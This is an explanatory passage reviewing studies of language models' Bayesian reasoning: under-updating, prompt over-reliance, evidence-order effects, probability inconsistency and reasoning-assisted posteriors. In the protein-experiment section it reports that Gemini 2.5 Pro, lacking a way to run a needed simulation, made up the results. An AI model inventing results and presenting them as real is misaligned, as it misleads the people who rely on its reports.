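A perfect Bayesian's observed update would equal the expected one. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a model with about 15 billion parameters, and it generally rose with size. But every model updated too little. In the larger model, the observed update in log odds grew only 0.48 times as fast as the expected one, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 would typically multiply them by about 9. This resembles deliberately raising the likelihood to a power below 1 as a precaution, except that nobody chose the power. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is related to the evidence texts being much less probable than the options. They tested only models trained purely on prediction.

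*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes the opposite mistake. A model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis was given 25 facts supporting it and 25 contradicting it. If the two sets are equally strong, they cancel out and the model's belief should not change. Instead, its probability fell to 0.51, while an explicit calculation combining its prior with the evidence gave 0.74. *AutoDiscovery* suggests that training models to follow instructions makes them rely too heavily on the prompt. That could explain why Imran's models, which had no such training, erred in the other direction.

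The order of the evidence also affects models' conclusions, although it shouldn't when the items are the same. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant. The probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which a juror might reasonably take as a sign that the prosecutor had nothing better left. The models' conclusions depended on the order even when they were instructed to update by Bayes' rule.

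More recent models do much better if they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, someone can sell it bets on both for a total of $1.10, which together will pay exactly $1. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, they could usually exploit the answers this way in more than half of their test cases. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions within one conversation, the figure was 10 per cent.

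They then invented worlds containing eight classes of protein and told the models the prior for each class and the exact rules governing experimental results. The models chose experiments and updated after each result. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the correct class, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian would. The three models that could use reasoning came close to the exact posterior when they did, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

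In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian's performance.

These experiments tested the models' calculations under conditions that don't hold when a claim may be false. Filbry and colleagues gave the models the correct likelihoods and a list of hypotheses that always included the truth, and every reported result had occurred. Someone reading a suspicious document has to estimate the likelihoods, which depend on how often people forge such documents. Suppose a claim has a prior of 1 per cent, and the document supporting it deserves a likelihood ratio of 2 because forgeries are common. A model that uses 100 instead will calculate a posterior of about 50 per cent rather than about 2 per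 cent, even if its arithmetic is correct.
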